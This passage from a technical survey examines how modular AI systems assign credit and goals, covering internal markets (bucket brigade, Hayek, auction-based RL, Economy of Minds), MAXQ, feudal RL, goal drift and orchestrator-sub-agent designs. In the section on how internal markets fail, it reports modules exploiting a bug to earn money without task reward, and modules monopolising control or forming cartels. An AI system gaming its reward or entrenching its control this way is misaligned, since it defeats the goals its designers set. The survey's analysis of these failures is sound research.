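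*Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of full runs by training a reward model to predict how useful each module's output will be. It runs the system as far as one module, samples two outputs from that module, and completes the task several times from each. The reward model learns to give a higher score to the output that led to better results. *Optimas* can then adjust each module's prompt, settings or model parameters to raise its predicted reward.

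These rewards go out of date as the system changes. For example, a better extractor may handle messy text that used to cause errors, so the old reward for the image reader would penalise messiness too heavily. Optimas therefore keeps updating the reward models with small batches of new comparisons, and accepts a change to a module only if the whole system does better on a validation set. This check is necessary because the reward models picked the better of two outputs only 78% of the time on average. GPT-4o, given 20 examples, was right about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

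Optimas scored highest on all five tasks, which included product recommendation, medical questions and programming. Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 11.92% over the best baseline, but for two tasks they did not use the highest competing score in their results. Using that score for every task lowers the average to about 10.6%. This is still a substantial gain, and Optimas needed a similar number of system runs to the two main competing methods.

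### Credit for every parameter

Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, assigns credit in much finer detail. It works backwards from the final error and calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect that error. If the image reader has a parameter a and passes its output x to the extractor, which returns y, then the effect of a on the error L is

∂L/∂a = ∂L/∂y × ∂y/∂x × ∂x/∂a

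One backward pass gives this figure for every parameter in both modules. The small networks in neural module networks learned this way.

Every link in the chain has to be differentiable, meaning that a small change in its input has a small effect on its output that the program can calculate. A database lookup breaks the chain, and so does a model the company can use only over the internet. TextGrad, a method for systems of this kind, replaces calculated effects with written feedback from a language model. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it beat the unoptimised system on only one of five tasks, although they were testing it as a competitor to their own method.

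With backpropagation, the effect of updating one part also depends on how the other parts are updated. Suppose the input is 1, the reader multiplies it by a, the extractor multiplies the result by b, and the right answer is 6. The error is (ab − 6)², so if a and b both start at 2, the error is 4. Backpropagation gives a gradient of −8 for each parameter, and a typical update might subtract a tenth of that, raising the parameter to 2.8. Changing only a would cut the error to 0.16, but changing both gives an output of 7.84, which overshoots 6 and leaves an error of 3.39.

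Smaller updates prevent the overshoot, but the two modules still learn to fit each other. Training might end with a = 2 and b = 3 in one system and a = 6 and b = 1 in another. Both systems give the right answer, 6, but combining the second system's reader with the first system's extractor gives 18. To keep the modules replaceable, the designer has to specify what passes between them, for example by also training the reader to return the exact text of the invoice.

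## Paying modules through an internal market

Difference rewards and learned reward models both need a procedure outside the modules to work out what each module contributed. In an internal market, modules bid for the right to act, the winner pays the module that acted before it, and each module's reward is its own profit. The system therefore doesn't have to rerun a task without a module or trace an error back through all the others.

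### The bucket brigade

The computer scientist John Holland proposed such a scheme in 1985 and called it the bucket brigade, after a line of people passing buckets of water towards a fire. According to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025), Holland's modules are if-then rules that bid to post messages on a shared board. The winners of each round act and pay their bids to the winners of the previous round.

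Suppose a planner, an executor and a verifier handle an invoice, and only one module acts at a time. The planner bids 2 for its turn and decides which checks the invoice needs. The executor bids 5 and carries them out. The verifier bids 6, confirms the result and pays the invoice. The payment is correct and earns a reward of 10. The planner has no earlier module to pay, so its 2 goes to the house, an account that belongs to none of the modules.

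| Module | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 to the house | 5 from the executor | 3 |
| Executor | 5 to the planner | 6 from the verifier | 1 |
| Verifier | 6 to the executor | 10 as reward | 4 |

The three gains and the house's 2 add up to 10, so the payments have divided the reward without any calculation of credit.

If the payment turns out to be wrong and the reward is 0, the verifier loses 6, while the planner and executor still gain 3 and 1. The verifier takes this loss even if the executor made the mistake, but over later episodes the loss moves back to the executor. Suppose the executor's work leads to a correct payment only half the time. The verifier then pays 6 per turn and receives 5 on average, so it eventually runs out of money. If a more cautious verifier replaces it and bids 4, the executor pays 5 and receives 4, so the executor now loses money. In a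 long chain, this correction can take many episodes to reach the module at fault.

According to *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020), Jürgen Schmidhuber improved the scheme in 1987 by requiring credit conservation, meaning that one module receives exactly what another pays. If the executor paid 5 but the planner received 7, the planner would gain 2 units that came from no reward. In 1989 Schmidhuber adapted the bucket brigade to neural networks, where the payments were changes to the network's weights.

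### Baum's Hayek machine

In the 1990s, Eric Baum combined the auction with strict property rights and a form of evolution. He called his system Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people coordinate using knowledge that no central authority could collect. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a version in which each module is a computer program with an amount of wealth. In every auction, each module simulates running on the current situation, estimates the value of the result, and bids that estimate, or all its wealth if it has less. The winner pays the previous winner, carries out its actions, and collects any reward plus the next winning bid.

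A module with more than ten times the starting wealth creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy its starting wealth and takes about a tenth of the copy's profits. Every module pays a small tax on each instruction it runs. When a module's wealth falls below the starting amount, the system removes the module and returns its remaining wealth to its creator.

Hayek follows three principles: everything has an owner, every sale is voluntary, and money is conserved. The module that wins an auction owns the whole simulated world until the next sale, and only that module can act on the world or receive its rewards. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding every other module, which costs nothing because the owner pays itself. Baum and Durdanovic argue that if modules make only profitable trades under these principles, a new module can earn money only by increasing the total reward from outside.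 Hayek's first modules are random programs that make bad trades, so the argument depends on bankruptcy removing them.

The main test was Blocks World, which has four stacks of coloured blocks. The first stack is a fixed template, and the other three contain the same colours in a random arrangement. The system moves one block at a time. It must copy the template onto the second stack and then declare that it has finished, and it receives a reward only at that point. Training began with a single block and moved to taller templates as the system improved.

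In its best run, Hayek solved almost 90% of problems with templates 200 blocks high. Its population had a thousand or more modules, and hundreds of them acted in turn on a single problem. Baum and Durdanovic recognised three types of module, though nobody had assigned these roles. Cleaners removed wrong blocks from the second stack, stackers added correct ones, and closers declared the job finished. A stacker's bid rose with the number of correct blocks its actions would leave, so the stacker that made the most progress usually won.

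That run had a large hint, a hand-written function that counts the correct blocks. Without it, Hayek evolved an approximation of the function and solved problems of about 50 blocks. With an extra instruction that chose randomly between two pieces of code, it evolved the exact function, but this ran so slowly that the system had reached only 20 blocks after a week. Baum and Durdanovic also trained a neural network to evaluate positions. On an easier version of the task, it managed 8 blocks with the counting function and 4 without. The market did better than the neural network with or without the hint, but the same researchers built both.

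Given a function that counts correct squares, Hayek learned to solve 80% of Rubik's cubes scrambled by 20 quarter-turns and 40% of those scrambled by 30, then stopped improving. As a cube gets closer to being solved, each further step needs a longer piece of code to avoid undoing earlier progress. Random mutation rarely produces such code, and a market can reward a useful step only after some module has discovered it.

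### Why a second-price auction helps

Chang and colleagues knew of no proof that bidding in these earlier systems would produce the best result for the whole system, so they designed an auction for which they could prove something close to that. Each module has a fixed way of changing the current state and a learned policy for bidding. A module's Q-value in a state is the total reward the system can expect if that module acts now and the best module acts at every later step. If all modules bid their Q-values, the highest bidder is always the best choice. The auction therefore needs a payment rule that makes bidding the Q-value the most profitable choice for each module.

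If winners pay their own bids, a module profits by bidding less than its turn is worth. Chang and colleagues use a second-price, or Vickrey, auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a turn is worth 6 to the executor. If the best rival bid is 5, the executor pays 5 and gains 1 with any bid above 5, and it loses the auction if it bids less than 5. If the best rival bid is 7, the executor can win only by bidding more than 7, and would then lose 1. Bidding exactly 6 is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as any other bid whatever the rivals do.

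The argument treats the value of 6 as fixed, but in a market it depends on the next sale. Chang and colleagues define the profit, or utility, of the winning module i at time t as

U_i = r_t + γ max_k b_k(t + 1) − max_{j≠i} b_j(t)

Here r_t is the reward for the step, b_k(t + 1) is module k's bid in the next auction, and b_j(t) is a rival's bid in the current one. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later income count for less. Losing modules get 0. For example, if the step earns no reward, γ is 1, the highest bid in the next auction is 6, and the best rival bid in the current one is 4, the executor's profit is 0 + 6 − 4 = 2.

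If the highest bid in the next auction were only 3, the same turn would be worth 3, and the executor would lose 1 by winning it. The best bid now depends on what the other modules do, so truthful bidding is no longer a dominant strategy. It is still a Nash equilibrium: no module can gain by changing its bid while the others keep theirs. If all the others bid their Q-values, the executor's revenue from winning is the reward for its step plus the discounted highest Q-value at the next step. This sum is the executor's own Q-value, so the second-price argument applies again.

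The result is stronger for tasks with a fixed last step. Truthful bidding is dominant in the final auction because no sale follows it. This fixes the value of winning the previous auction, so truthful bidding is dominant there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier auction. Truthful bidding is then the only equilibrium left after repeatedly eliminating bids that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

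### Why every module gets a clone

Under the second-price rule, the previous winner receives the highest bid but the current winner pays only the second-highest, so the market creates the difference from nothing. If the executor bids 100 and its best rival bids 0, the planner receives 100 and the executor pays 0. The planner's turn then seems far more valuable than it is, an effect Chang and colleagues call a market bubble.

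Such bids can also be stable. In one of their examples, a turn is worth 1 to the first module and 2 to the second, and the modules bid 100 and 0. The first wins and pays nothing. The second is the better choice, but it would have to pay 100 to win a turn worth 2. Neither module can do better by changing only its own bid.

Chang and colleagues therefore give each module a clone that changes the state in the same way. At the truthful equilibrium, a module and its clone have the same Q-value and make the same bid, so the second-highest bid equals the highest. The winner then pays what it bid, and credit is conserved because the previous winner receives that amount. Clones also compete with each other, which discourages careless bids. But cloning does not rule out every bad equilibrium, because one clone could still bid 100 while every other module bids 0. In the main experiments, the two clones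 shared one bidding network, so learning to overbid would raise both bids and therefore the price.

The theorem assumes that one module acts at a time, that bidders see the complete state, and that the next state depends only on the current state and the module that acts. It shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that modules that are still learning will reach it.

In practice the learned bids were partly random, so clones did not always bid the same amount. Chang and colleagues tested this in a corridor of six positions with a reward at the right end. Under the original payment rule, the module for moving left outbid the module for moving right, even with clones. The version that learned fastest paid the previous winner the second-highest bid instead of the highest, so the amounts paid and received always matched.

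Chang and colleagues also tested whether a market could adapt to a new goal. In a simulated world called Two Rooms, the system had to open a red door and reach a coloured square in the next room. It had three frozen modules, one trained beforehand to open the door, one to go to the green square and one to go to the blue square. The first task rewarded reaching the green square, and the second rewarded reaching the blue one. For comparison, they trained a single controller to choose among the same three modules.

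The market learned the first task from less experience and adapted to the second much faster. Its parameters also changed less during the switch, which fits the idea that each module can adjust its own bids without disturbing the others. Both systems had the same ready-made skills, so the difference came from how they learned to choose among them. However, the experiment covered only one change of reward among three modules, averaged over three training runs. In another test, a market of six image-editing modules learned to undo the rotation and shift of handwritten digits so that a fixed classifier could read them. It earned an average reward of 0.933 out of 1, with no other system for comparison.

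### An economy of language-model modules

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su et al., 2026) applies the bucket brigade to modules that all use the same frozen language model and differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth. Each module has a trigger prompt for judging whether to act in the current state and another prompt that tells it how to act. The highest bidder among the triggered modules wins and pays its bid to the previous winner.

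The system sets a module's bid once, in the first auction for which the module's trigger fires, at slightly more than the highest rival bid, so the new module wins and gets at least one trial. A module that bids more than its turn is worth loses money and goes bankrupt. If it bids less, it accumulates money, and the system makes copies of it with slightly higher bids. Prices can therefore approach the value of a turn even though no module changes its bid. Qi and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that situations recur, payoffs stay stable and near-optimal new modules keep arriving. In a real run, payoffs can shift whenever the population of modules changes.

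Modules also pay rent at intervals, so one that never wins eventually goes bankrupt. A language model writes the prompts for new modules, either by slightly changing a rich module's prompt or by trying to correct the faults of a failed module. During testing, the system freezes the population, stops all payments and uses the bids only to decide which module acts.

In a run on scientific research questions, the executor's prompt grew from four instructions to eight, adding checks such as counting equations against unknowns and substituting the result back into the original equations. An early success took ten steps, including three by verifiers. A later success on a different question took three steps and used no verifiers, although they were still available. Qi and colleagues see this as coordination that nobody designed, but they had chosen the starting roles and allowed only answering modules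 to bid near the end of a task.

They tested the system in five domains. A complete agent in these comparisons is one that can attempt the whole task by itself.

| Domain | Economy of Minds | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH), Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% in the best run, 43.9% on average | Complete agent 51.9% |
| The same, Gemma-2-9B | 45.1% | Complete agent 44.3% |
| Financial research | 60.0% | ReAct 45.0%, debate between agents 50.0%, self-improving agent 50.0% |
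| Scientific research | 20.0% at best, 8.5% on average | Self-improving agent 5.0% at best, 1.8% on average |
| Running neural networks on a chip (energy × time, lower is better) | 39.3 | Complete agent 43.1, specialised optimiser 80.2 |
| Sending data between clouds (cost, lower is better) | $657 at best | OpenEvolve $930 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that a market of limited modules can match or beat a complete agent. The modules were limited on MATH, where each could write at most 64 to 256 tokens (short pieces of text) per turn. The Llama modules solved 15.9% of the problems before training and 57.0% in the best run after it. But the market's average was 43.9%, below the complete agent's 51.9%, which is an officially published figure that Qi and colleagues did not reproduce under their own conditions. With Gemma, the market's lead is 0.8 points and the reported spread of its results is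 4.1.

The two sides also had different resources. The economy improved its prompts on 100 training problems, and on each test problem every module used the language model to check its trigger at every step. The MATH results are good evidence that training made a population of weak modules much stronger, but not that the market beats the same model working alone.

The financial and scientific tests had 20 questions each, so the economy's 10-point lead over its nearest competitor in finance amounts to two questions. The best science score was chosen from several evaluations on the same questions, which exaggerates performance, as it did for the 20 image readers.

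The two design tasks give better support. On the chip task, the economy's average over 24 problems was 9% lower than that of a complete agent using the same language model. On the cloud task, its best cost was 29% below OpenEvolve's. Qi and colleagues describe $673 as their average cost in one place and their best in another, but either way it is well below $930. Repeatedly sampling a group of agents without market selection never brought the cost below $999.

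When Qi and colleagues removed parts of the system in the financial domain, they found that the auction mattered least to average accuracy.

| Version | Average accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No new modules based on successful ones | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No new modules based on failed ones | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auction lowered the score by 4.5 points, or about one question in 20. Most of the measured benefit came from rewriting prompts. The payments may still have helped, because they determine which modules earn enough to be copied, but this test does not isolate that effect.

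### How internal markets fail

Holland's classifier systems, which were built around the bucket brigade, had a free-rider problem. Many rules could be active at once and share the reward, so a rule could profit by being active when the reward arrived, even if its action did harm. Baum and Durdanovic think this is why such systems rarely sustained chains of more than a few modules.

Their control runs support the emphasis on strict rules. In one, they chose the auction winner at random, with higher bids more likely to win, as a later designer of classifier systems had suggested. Hayek then never solved problems of more than six blocks, even with the counting function. In other runs, a rule change or a bug in the code let modules gain money without earning any reward. The population quickly learned to exploit this and stopped cooperating on the task. If taxes took too much money out of the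 system, the economy collapsed and the modules became almost random.

A search that exploits its evaluator fails in a similar way, but an internal market has more places where such a fault can occur. Even with a perfect evaluator, the system can go wrong if one payment between modules doesn't balance.

A module can also hold on to control. In one of Chang and colleagues' simulations without clones, a module kept buying the same state from itself and earned 0.3 at each step, although taking turns with another module would have earned 0.5. Adding clones led to a better equilibrium. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest charging the current owner a small fraction of its wealth at each step, so that a module loses wealth if it keeps control without earning anything.

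Qi and colleagues tested whether a module with more abilities would take over. They added a generalist with access to all four financial research tools to a population of modules that had one tool each. The generalist briefly multiplied, then fell back to a single copy, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight modules each. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the generalist's prompt, which had filled up with broad precautions while the specialists' prompts became more precise. They tested only one population on one kind of task, so a monopoly could still arise elsewhere.

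Cartels are harder to remove by bankruptcy. If two modules pass control back and forth at a price of 50, their payments cancel out, but an outsider whose turn is worth 8 can never outbid them. Qi and colleagues prove that a group dies out if it and every smaller group within it lose money in dealings with the outside. They acknowledge that a group that at least breaks even may survive and become a monopoly. Such a group may be a good team, but its accounts alone do not show whether it is keeping out a better one.

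### Selling parts of the state

In all these markets, the winner buys control of the entire state. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call this a deep market. They propose an alternative, the wide market, which divides the state into separate goods. In the invoice assistant, one module could buy the image and sell its text while another bought the bank details and sold a verified account. The two modules could work at the same time, and neither would have to estimate the value of the whole job.

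A module in a wide market can calculate what to offer for an input from the price of its output. If one more unit of input produces two more units of output, and each of those sells for 3, that input is worth up to 6. Repeating this calculation from the final buyers back to the first sellers has the same mathematical form as backpropagation.

Setting prices becomes harder, because the value of one good may depend on which others the module has. For example, verified bank details are of little use without the amount to pay. Finding prices that make all the trades fit together can take an impractical amount of computation, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume a procedure that finds them. They report no experiments. They also acknowledge that trying many modules blindly is less efficient than following gradients, that the system must store many modules it may not use, and that they have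 yet to prove when such markets converge on a good solution.

### Where the goal is

An auction decides which module runs, while the external reward and the payment rules define the system's goal. The auction itself contains no goal, and no module needs to hold the goal of the whole system. Chang and colleagues write, "Ultimately currency is grounded in the reward." Each earlier module's profit depends on a later module being willing to pay, and the last module pays because it expects an external reward.

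The payment rules can change what the system works towards even when the reward stays the same. Hayek's tax on instructions makes saving computing time part of the goal. Rent favours modules that act often. A module that recognises a rare type of fraud could therefore go bankrupt before the next case arrives, even if catching that fraud is worth more than all the rent it would have paid.

A designer can give the system a new goal by changing the reward, but the bids reflect the old reward until the modules learn new bids, as they had to in Two Rooms, or are replaced. ACT-R and Soar, by contrast, store the goal as data, so their rules can respond to a new goal immediately. Economy of Minds stops giving rewards when its population is frozen for use. A user can still ask a new question, because the modules read it as part of the state, but changing the reward has no effect until training resumes.

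## How a part of the system is given a goal

Most modular systems, unlike an internal market, assign goals directly. The controller gives a part a subgoal, and the part works out the steps. Suppose the invoice assistant's controller needs a sub-agent to find the bank account a supplier really uses. A designer can give the sub-agent this goal in four ways.

| Form of the goal | What the part can do with it | How the controller changes or withdraws it |
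|---|---|---|
| A reward used in training | Act on the habits that the reward produced, with no statement of the goal to consult | It can't do so during a job. Someone has to retrain the part, or the controller has to stop calling it |
| An input at run time, such as a supplier number | Pursue any goal of the kinds it met in training | It sends a different value |
| A stopping condition, such as "two records agree on the account" | Recognise that the job is over, without learning how to get there | It replaces the condition or interrupts the part |
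| A written instruction | Plan from it, notice that it is ambiguous and ask about it, but also misread it | It writes a new instruction, though the old one may stay in the text that the model reads |

Designers often combine rewards in training with written instructions. A part usually needs the reward to learn what an input means, and the instruction usually specifies when to stop. Training can also leave a part with aims that nobody assigned, and a later instruction may not remove them.

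### A manager that rewards obedience

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, from the early 1990s, Dayan and Hinton combined a run-time input with a training reward. Their system had to find a goal square in a 32 × 32 maze. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on, with a manager for each area at each level. A manager can order the level below to move to the next area north, south, east or west, or to search inside the current area. Only the lowest level moves the agent. Each manager uses Q-learning to estimate how well each choice turns out in each situation, which includes the order the manager has received.

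Under a rule called reward hiding, a manager rewards the manager below it for carrying out an order, whether or not the order was wise. If the order was to go east, the lower manager earns the reward by going east, even when the goal is to the west, and earns nothing for finding the goal by disobeying. Under another rule, information hiding, the lower manager does not see its own manager's task, and the higher manager sees only whether the lower one carried out the order and at what cost, not how.

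At first, an order is just a signal that comes with a particular pattern of rewards. After training, its meaning for the lower-level manager that receives it is the effect it has on that manager's choices.

Reward hiding breaks the condition that Wolpert and Tumer called "factored", since a lower manager's reward can rise while the system's score falls. But no part is penalized for following a bad order from above, and the lower levels can become good at moving around before the system has ever reached the goal. A manager also updates its estimates only when the levels below carried out its order, because otherwise it would learn about an order that was not followed.

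Dayan and Hinton compared this system with ordinary Q-learning. The feudal system was slower at first because it wasted many moves on orders that were impossible or that the lower levels could not yet carry out. Later it learned much faster. When they moved the goal, the feudal system was slow to stop searching the old place, but then explored efficiently because the lower levels had already learned how to get around. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either system and advised caution about the results. The division into areas led to some poor moves, such as going north from a square where south was better.

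### Where a task starts and ends

A feudal order to move ends when the agent enters another area. Many tasks have no such natural boundary, so the designer has to specify one. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call a course of action with explicit boundaries an option. It has three components:

- an initiation set I, which contains the states in which the option may start;
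- a policy π, which chooses actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition β, where β(s) is the probability that the option ends on reaching state s.

For an option that opens a door, the initiation set I contains the states in which a door is present, π is a policy for reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the termination condition β ends the option when the door is open. The controller then chooses another option. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, so a controller can use the same method to compare a single action such as "turn left" with a longer option such as "go to the charger".

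An option can end without succeeding. One that docks a robot with its battery charger might end when the robot has docked or when the charger is out of sight. A designer can also add a time limit, but the option then has to depend on its own history, because the current state does not show how long it has been running. A controller that learns only that an option has ended therefore still has to find out how it ended. Sutton and colleagues show that the controller can also use the results of its planning to interrupt options before they end, and so do better than it had planned.

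In the simplest form of this approach, a programmer supplies the policy. Thomas Dietterich's MAXQ method, also from the late 1990s, lets each part learn its own policy. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008) explains that the programmer specifies when a subtask ends, which actions or smaller subtasks it may use, and how good each possible ending is. This last item is a local reward, which Dietterich calls a pseudo-reward because it guides learning but does not count towards the system's score. In practice, he gave endings that reached the subgoal a pseudo-reward of 0 and all others a fixed penalty, such as −100.

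MAXQ divides the expected reward between a part and the task that called it:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here V(a, s) is the expected reward while subtask a runs from state s, and C(i, s, a) is the expected reward for completing the parent task i afterwards. In Dietterich's example, a taxi receives a reward of 20 for delivering a passenger and −1 for each action. Fetching the passenger takes one move and one pick-up, so V is −2. Delivering the passenger then takes seven moves and a put-down, so C is 20 − 8 = 12, and V + C is 10.

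This division lets each part ignore most of the problem. The taxi task has 500 states, one for each combination of 25 squares, 5 possible places for the passenger and 4 destinations. The navigation part needs only the taxi's square and its current target, which gives 100 combinations. The system can use this part both to fetch the passenger and to deliver them. In Dietterich's experiments, MAXQ learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning when its parts ignored irrelevant information. When they did not, it performed about as well as an earlier hierarchical method, or worse.

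### A subgoal that misleads

A part that ignores the rest of the problem can achieve its subgoal and still make the overall result worse. Suppose a robot has to reach a charging point outside the room it is in, and the room has two doors. If the controller gives one part the subgoal of leaving the room in as few steps as possible, that part will choose the nearer door, even if the route to the charging point is shorter through the other one.

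| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the charging point | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Far | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The part takes the near door because it counts only the steps inside the room, and the robot walks 13 steps instead of 9.

Dietterich, who uses a similar maze, calls a result like the 13-step path recursively optimal, meaning that each part has the best policy for its own reward, given the policies of the parts it calls. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest total reward that the division into parts allows, which here means taking the 9-step path. Even that policy may not be the best possible. If the designer had let the part use only the near door, the 9-step path would be excluded and the 13-step path would be hierarchically optimal.

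In MAXQ's terms, the near door has a V of −3 and a C of −10, and the far door has a V of −5 and a C of −4. The part that chooses the door uses only V, but the information that would correct its choice is in C, which belongs to the parent task.

One fix is to put that information into the local reward. If leaving by the near door earns −10 and leaving by the far door earns −4, the part compares totals of −13 and −9 and takes the far door. Any gap above 2 between the two penalties would be enough from this starting square. Other squares need different gaps, but setting the penalties to the exact values works from every square. Programmers rarely know those values in advance. Dietterich describes a 1995 method by Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin that starts with guesses and corrects them, but it has to solve the whole problem repeatedly. This is not always faster than solving the problem without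 a hierarchy.

A designer could instead give the part the destination as an input. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that MAXQ lets designers do this only for the subtasks where the destination matters. A part that receives the destination has more to learn, because in a room of 40 squares with 20 possible destinations, it faces 800 situations instead of 40.

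The controller could also give a more exact subgoal. If "leave by the near door" and "leave by the far door" are separate subtasks, the controller picks the door and the part needs no information about the destination. "Leave the room" misled the robot because it didn't specify which door to use, and that choice affected the controller's goal.

A badly chosen condition for ending a subtask can do more harm than a detour. In an example from Dietterich, the robot can also walk back through the doors, and its subtask for the second room ends when it either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back into the first room, whose subtask sends it out again, and this repeats forever. He reports that such mistakes are easy to make and can be hard to avoid in more complex problems.

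### When to keep a goal and when to drop it

A subgoal that was right when the controller gave it may be wrong ten steps later. Belief-desire-intention systems, a family of agent designs that goes back to the 1980s, treat whether to keep or drop a goal as a separate decision. Beliefs are the system's information about the world, desires are outcomes it favours, and an intention is an option it has committed to. Fan and Lan describe a cycle in which beliefs and desires generate options, a filter turns some of them into intentions, and each intention persists until a condition for reconsidering it is met. This persistence is meant to keep the system from drifting away from its goal or replanning endlessly.

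Designers in this tradition distinguish several strengths of commitment to a goal. Suppose a sub-agent has to get a supplier to confirm its bank account. A blindly committed agent keeps writing to the supplier until it believes it has the confirmation. A single-minded agent also stops if it believes confirmation is impossible, for example because the supplier has closed down. An open-minded agent also stops if the goal lapses, for example because the finance department cancels the invoice.

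Reconsidering a goal takes time, so a system should not do it constantly. Suppose a job takes 30 steps, and there is a 10% chance that its goal becomes pointless at some random moment. If the goal does become pointless, an agent that never checks wastes 15 steps on average, which works out to 1.5 steps per job. If a check takes as long as a tenth of a step, checking after every step adds almost 3 steps per job. Checking only after steps 10 and 20 adds 0.2 steps and reduces the average waste to 0.5, for a total of 0.7. If goals nearly always became pointless, the best interval between checks would be about two steps.

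A language agent has no such filter unless the program around it supplies one. Its goal is a piece of text, and other text accumulates beside it as the agent works. *Technical Report* (2025) measures goal drift, or movement away from the assigned goal, in a stock-buying task where some stocks suit the assigned goal and others suit a competing one. An agent drifts through action when it buys stocks that suit the competing goal or saves money it should have invested. In some runs, the agent first has to pursue an intermediate goal. It drifts through inaction if it fails to sell the stocks that served the intermediate goal once that phase is over.

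The distinction matters because an agent can make every later purchase correctly and still be working partly towards the old goal, for example by leaving 40% of its money in stocks from the earlier phase. Both scores measure only behaviour, so they do not show whether the agent lost track of its instruction, misread it or gave the competing goal more weight.

An agent can also keep a goal for too long. GAIA2, a 2026 benchmark that simulates email, calendar and messaging applications, includes Adaptability tasks, in which a user or an event changes the requirements while the agent is working. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoAgents, which fixes its team and plan in advance, solved none of 32 such tasks with any of three language models. An agent that ignored every change might get a perfect drift score and fail all of these tasks, so neither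 kind of test is enough alone.

Fan and Lan found current examples of lasting intentions, reconsideration, and agents that change their working method, but no system that combined all three. Feng and colleagues' system, which appeared after Fan and Lan had closed their collection, partly connects them because a sub-agent can ask the orchestrator to change its goal.

### Orders that a sub-agent can question

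In AOrchestra, a sub-agent's instruction, context and tools stay fixed until it finishes. Feng and colleagues calculate how long this delays the orchestrator's response to a problem. If the problem arises at a random moment in a run of H steps and the orchestrator can intervene only at the end, the average delay is H/2 steps, and the probability of intervening within δ steps is δ/H. If a problem in a 30-step run needs attention within 3 steps, the orchestrator has a 10% chance of intervening in time.

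The POrchestra system gives each new sub-agent a subgoal, a selected context, a set of tools and a budget of steps. At every step, the sub-agent can use a tool or send one of three types of message to hand in a result, request a revision or stop the work. Each message describes the sub-agent's progress, makes a specific request and includes the tool outputs that support it. The orchestrator can change the subgoal, context, tools or budget, and the same sub-agent then continues with its history intact.

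In one run, the task was to find the 2020 population estimate that Wikipedia gave, as of 1 January 2021, for the island the longest-lived vertebrate is named after. The sub-agent had tools for searching the web and reading pages. It identified Greenland but found only later figures in more than 20 further calls, so it requested access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator kept the subgoal, added a tool for running code, explained how to query Wikipedia's revision history and set a budget of 15 steps. The sub-agent's next call returned 56,081, which rounds to the correct answer, 56,000.

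Feng and colleagues tested POrchestra on GAIA, GAIA2 and SWE-bench Verified, using Gemini-3-Flash as the orchestrator and three different models as sub-agents. Each cell gives POrchestra's success rate, followed by that of the best of seven rival systems.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini-3-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, 165 tasks | 71.5%, 63.6% | 78.2%, 76.4% | 77.6%, 75.2% |
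| GAIA2, 128 tasks | 47.7%, 39.8% | 53.9%, 46.9% | 55.5%, 44.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | 71%, 70% | 77%, 76% | 79%, 78% |

POrchestra came first in all nine comparisons, but its lead on SWE-bench Verified was only one task each time. On GAIA, its lead ranged from 3 to 13 tasks. The best evidence comes from GAIA2, where circumstances change during the work and its lead was 9 to 14 tasks.

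POrchestra's largest lead there was 11 points, over ReAct with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ReAct ran that model alone, while POrchestra also used Gemini-3-Flash as its orchestrator. When both systems used only Gemini-3-Flash, the lead was 7 points. All systems had the same limit on total steps.

Feng and colleagues then stopped the orchestrator from revising each part of its instructions in turn, on GAIA2 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the sub-agent. Keeping the subgoal fixed lowered the score the most, by 10.2 points, which left POrchestra roughly level with ReAct. Keeping the context fixed lowered it by 7.8 points, the tools by 7.1 and the budget by 6.3. So most of POrchestra's advantage on these tasks depended on being able to change the goal during the work. Removing the supporting evidence from a message lowered the score more than removing either of its other two components.

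In a separate test, sub-agents lost access to tools at random moments. The system recovered in 92% of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. In another test, the orchestrator instead checked on its sub-agents every 5, 10 or 20 steps. More frequent checks improved recovery but cost more. On GAIA2, they helped with the Adaptability tasks but could interrupt the work and lower the overall score. A belief-desire-intention system faces the same trade-off over how often to reconsider.

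POrchestra was no more expensive overall than AOrchestra, even with the cost of its messages. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the sub-agent, a GAIA2 task cost about 10 cents in POrchestra and 17 cents in AOrchestra. A GAIA task cost about 8 cents in POrchestra, roughly a third of it for messages, and about 9 cents in AOrchestra.

Requests for revision also show which subgoals the orchestrator stated badly, and Feng and colleagues use them to train it. A language model reads each request and judges whether the original delegation was at fault, which it wasn't if the user simply changed the requirements. If it was, the model writes a hint, such as "include the rates you already have", and training moves the orchestrator towards the choice it would have made if it had seen the hint. With this method and ordinary training on successful runs, a 9-billion-parameter orchestrator scored 49.2% on GAIA2, compared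 with 46.1% without the hints, a difference of four tasks.

### Telling a sub-agent what its task is for

Feudal systems and MAXQ kept the learning problem small by hiding a task's purpose from the part that performed it. Dayan and Hinton concede that a part could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager if it knew the higher task. But they argue that if every part had this information, each would face a problem as large as the whole system's. In the two-door room, knowing the destination multiplied the number of situations by 20.

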